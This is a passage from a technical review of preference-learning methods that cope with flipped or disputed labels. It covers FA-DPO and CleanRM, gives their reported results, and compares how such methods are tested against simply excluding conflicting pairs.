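Xu and colleagues let the flip rate vary between pairs. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts each pair's flip probability, $\varepsilon$, from the lengths of the responses, how improbable the language model finds them and the current reward gap. If $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded preference, training pushes the reward gap with a force of

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon}\,(1-p)$$

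This formula covers all the standard treatments. At $\varepsilon = 0$ it is ordinary DPO. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the pair has no influence, as if the developer had excluded it. Above 0.5 the pair pushes the model in the opposite direction, as if the developer had flipped the label.

Random labels on a pair with a clear winner look the same as honest labels on two equally good responses, because both split 50/50. If the method assigns a high flip probability to pairs with small reward gaps, it will exclude pairs whose responses are close in quality.

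The main experiments largely avoided this problem. Before flipping any UltraFeedback labels, Xu and colleagues removed pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. In their other dataset, HH Golden, the chosen and rejected responses differ so much that ordinary DPO ordered 98.9% of test pairs correctly. Xu and colleagues also used a randomly initialised model, of the same general form as FA-DPO's detection model, to choose which labels to flip. That makes the flips easier to learn than most human errors.

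FA-DPO had a large advantage under these conditions. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO ordered 70.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO and 47.7% for robust DPO, which assumes a uniform flip rate. Without added flips, FA-DPO was still more accurate than DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), but the two models' responses had nearly the same win rates (66.9% and 67.0%).

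### A small set of clean labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the team that developed SelectiveRM, sets aside 5% of the training data with clean labels and uses it to estimate how flip rates vary across the rest. A small network predicts two flip rates for each remaining example, one for each direction. The method uses these rates to estimate the correct labels and adjusts the network until the estimates resemble the clean labels on similar texts. It then trains the reward model with the classical corrected loss, using each example's predicted rates.

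Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on ratings of single responses from HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They first converted the ratings to two classes and flipped some of the labels. The table shows the mean squared error on unflipped test labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.086 |
| Co-teaching, which trains on low-loss examples | 0.090 | 0.117 | 0.078 |
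| CleanRM with one flip rate for all examples | 0.081 | 0.114 | 0.077 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.065 | 0.107 | 0.057 |
| CleanRM | 0.059 | 0.102 | 0.049 |

Using a single flip rate instead of individual ones removed about half of the improvement over ordinary training on HelpSteer and about three-quarters on PKU-SafeRLHF. This is strong evidence against assuming a uniform rate when the real one varies. CleanRM also beat two methods that leave out suspect examples, though neither had access to the clean labels.

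When annotators really disagree, the correction depends on who provides the clean labels. Pan and colleagues describe two suitable replies to the same message, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. They say that neither quality is always more important, but then treat the practical reply as the true preference and votes for the reassuring one as potential noise. If experts with that view labelled the clean set, CleanRM would learn to treat votes for reassurance as errors. A developer with a written policy may want this, but the corrections would reflect that policy rather than show that the votes were mistaken.

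### Comparisons with exclusion

Few of these experiments test whether keeping conflicting pairs works better than removing them.

| Method | Main assumption | Labels used in tests | Comparison with exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymPO | The flip rate is the same for every pair | Random flips, and unaltered labels | None |
| Soft labels and variance-aware models | Vote shares reflect real preferences | Natural disagreement | None |
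| Ordinal regression | All annotators use the same thresholds | Graded preferences | None reported; compared with hand-set losses |
| RE-PO | There is one collective preference | Unaltered labels; artificial flips to check the estimates | None |
| RGPO | Each pair has one true answer or is a tie | Natural disagreement | None reported; removes inferred ties itself |
| FA-DPO | Measurable features predict flips | Artificial flips, and unaltered labels | No separate test |
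| CleanRM | The clean labels are correct | Artificial flips in ratings of single responses | Co-teaching and SelectiveRM |

The SymPO and FA-DPO papers come close to such a comparison because both include ROPO, which combines a robust loss with filtering. But the SymPO paper uses only ROPO's loss, and the FA-DPO paper doesn't test the filter separately. PrefCleanBench compares removal with flipping, but none of its 13 cleaning methods keeps a disputed pair with a soft label.

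MultiPref has four votes per pair, so a developer could test this directly. They could train one reward model on all the votes, one on majority votes, one on only the unanimous pairs, and one on the same number of randomly selected pairs. They could then compare each model's predictions with the vote shares on held-out pairs, including disputed ones.
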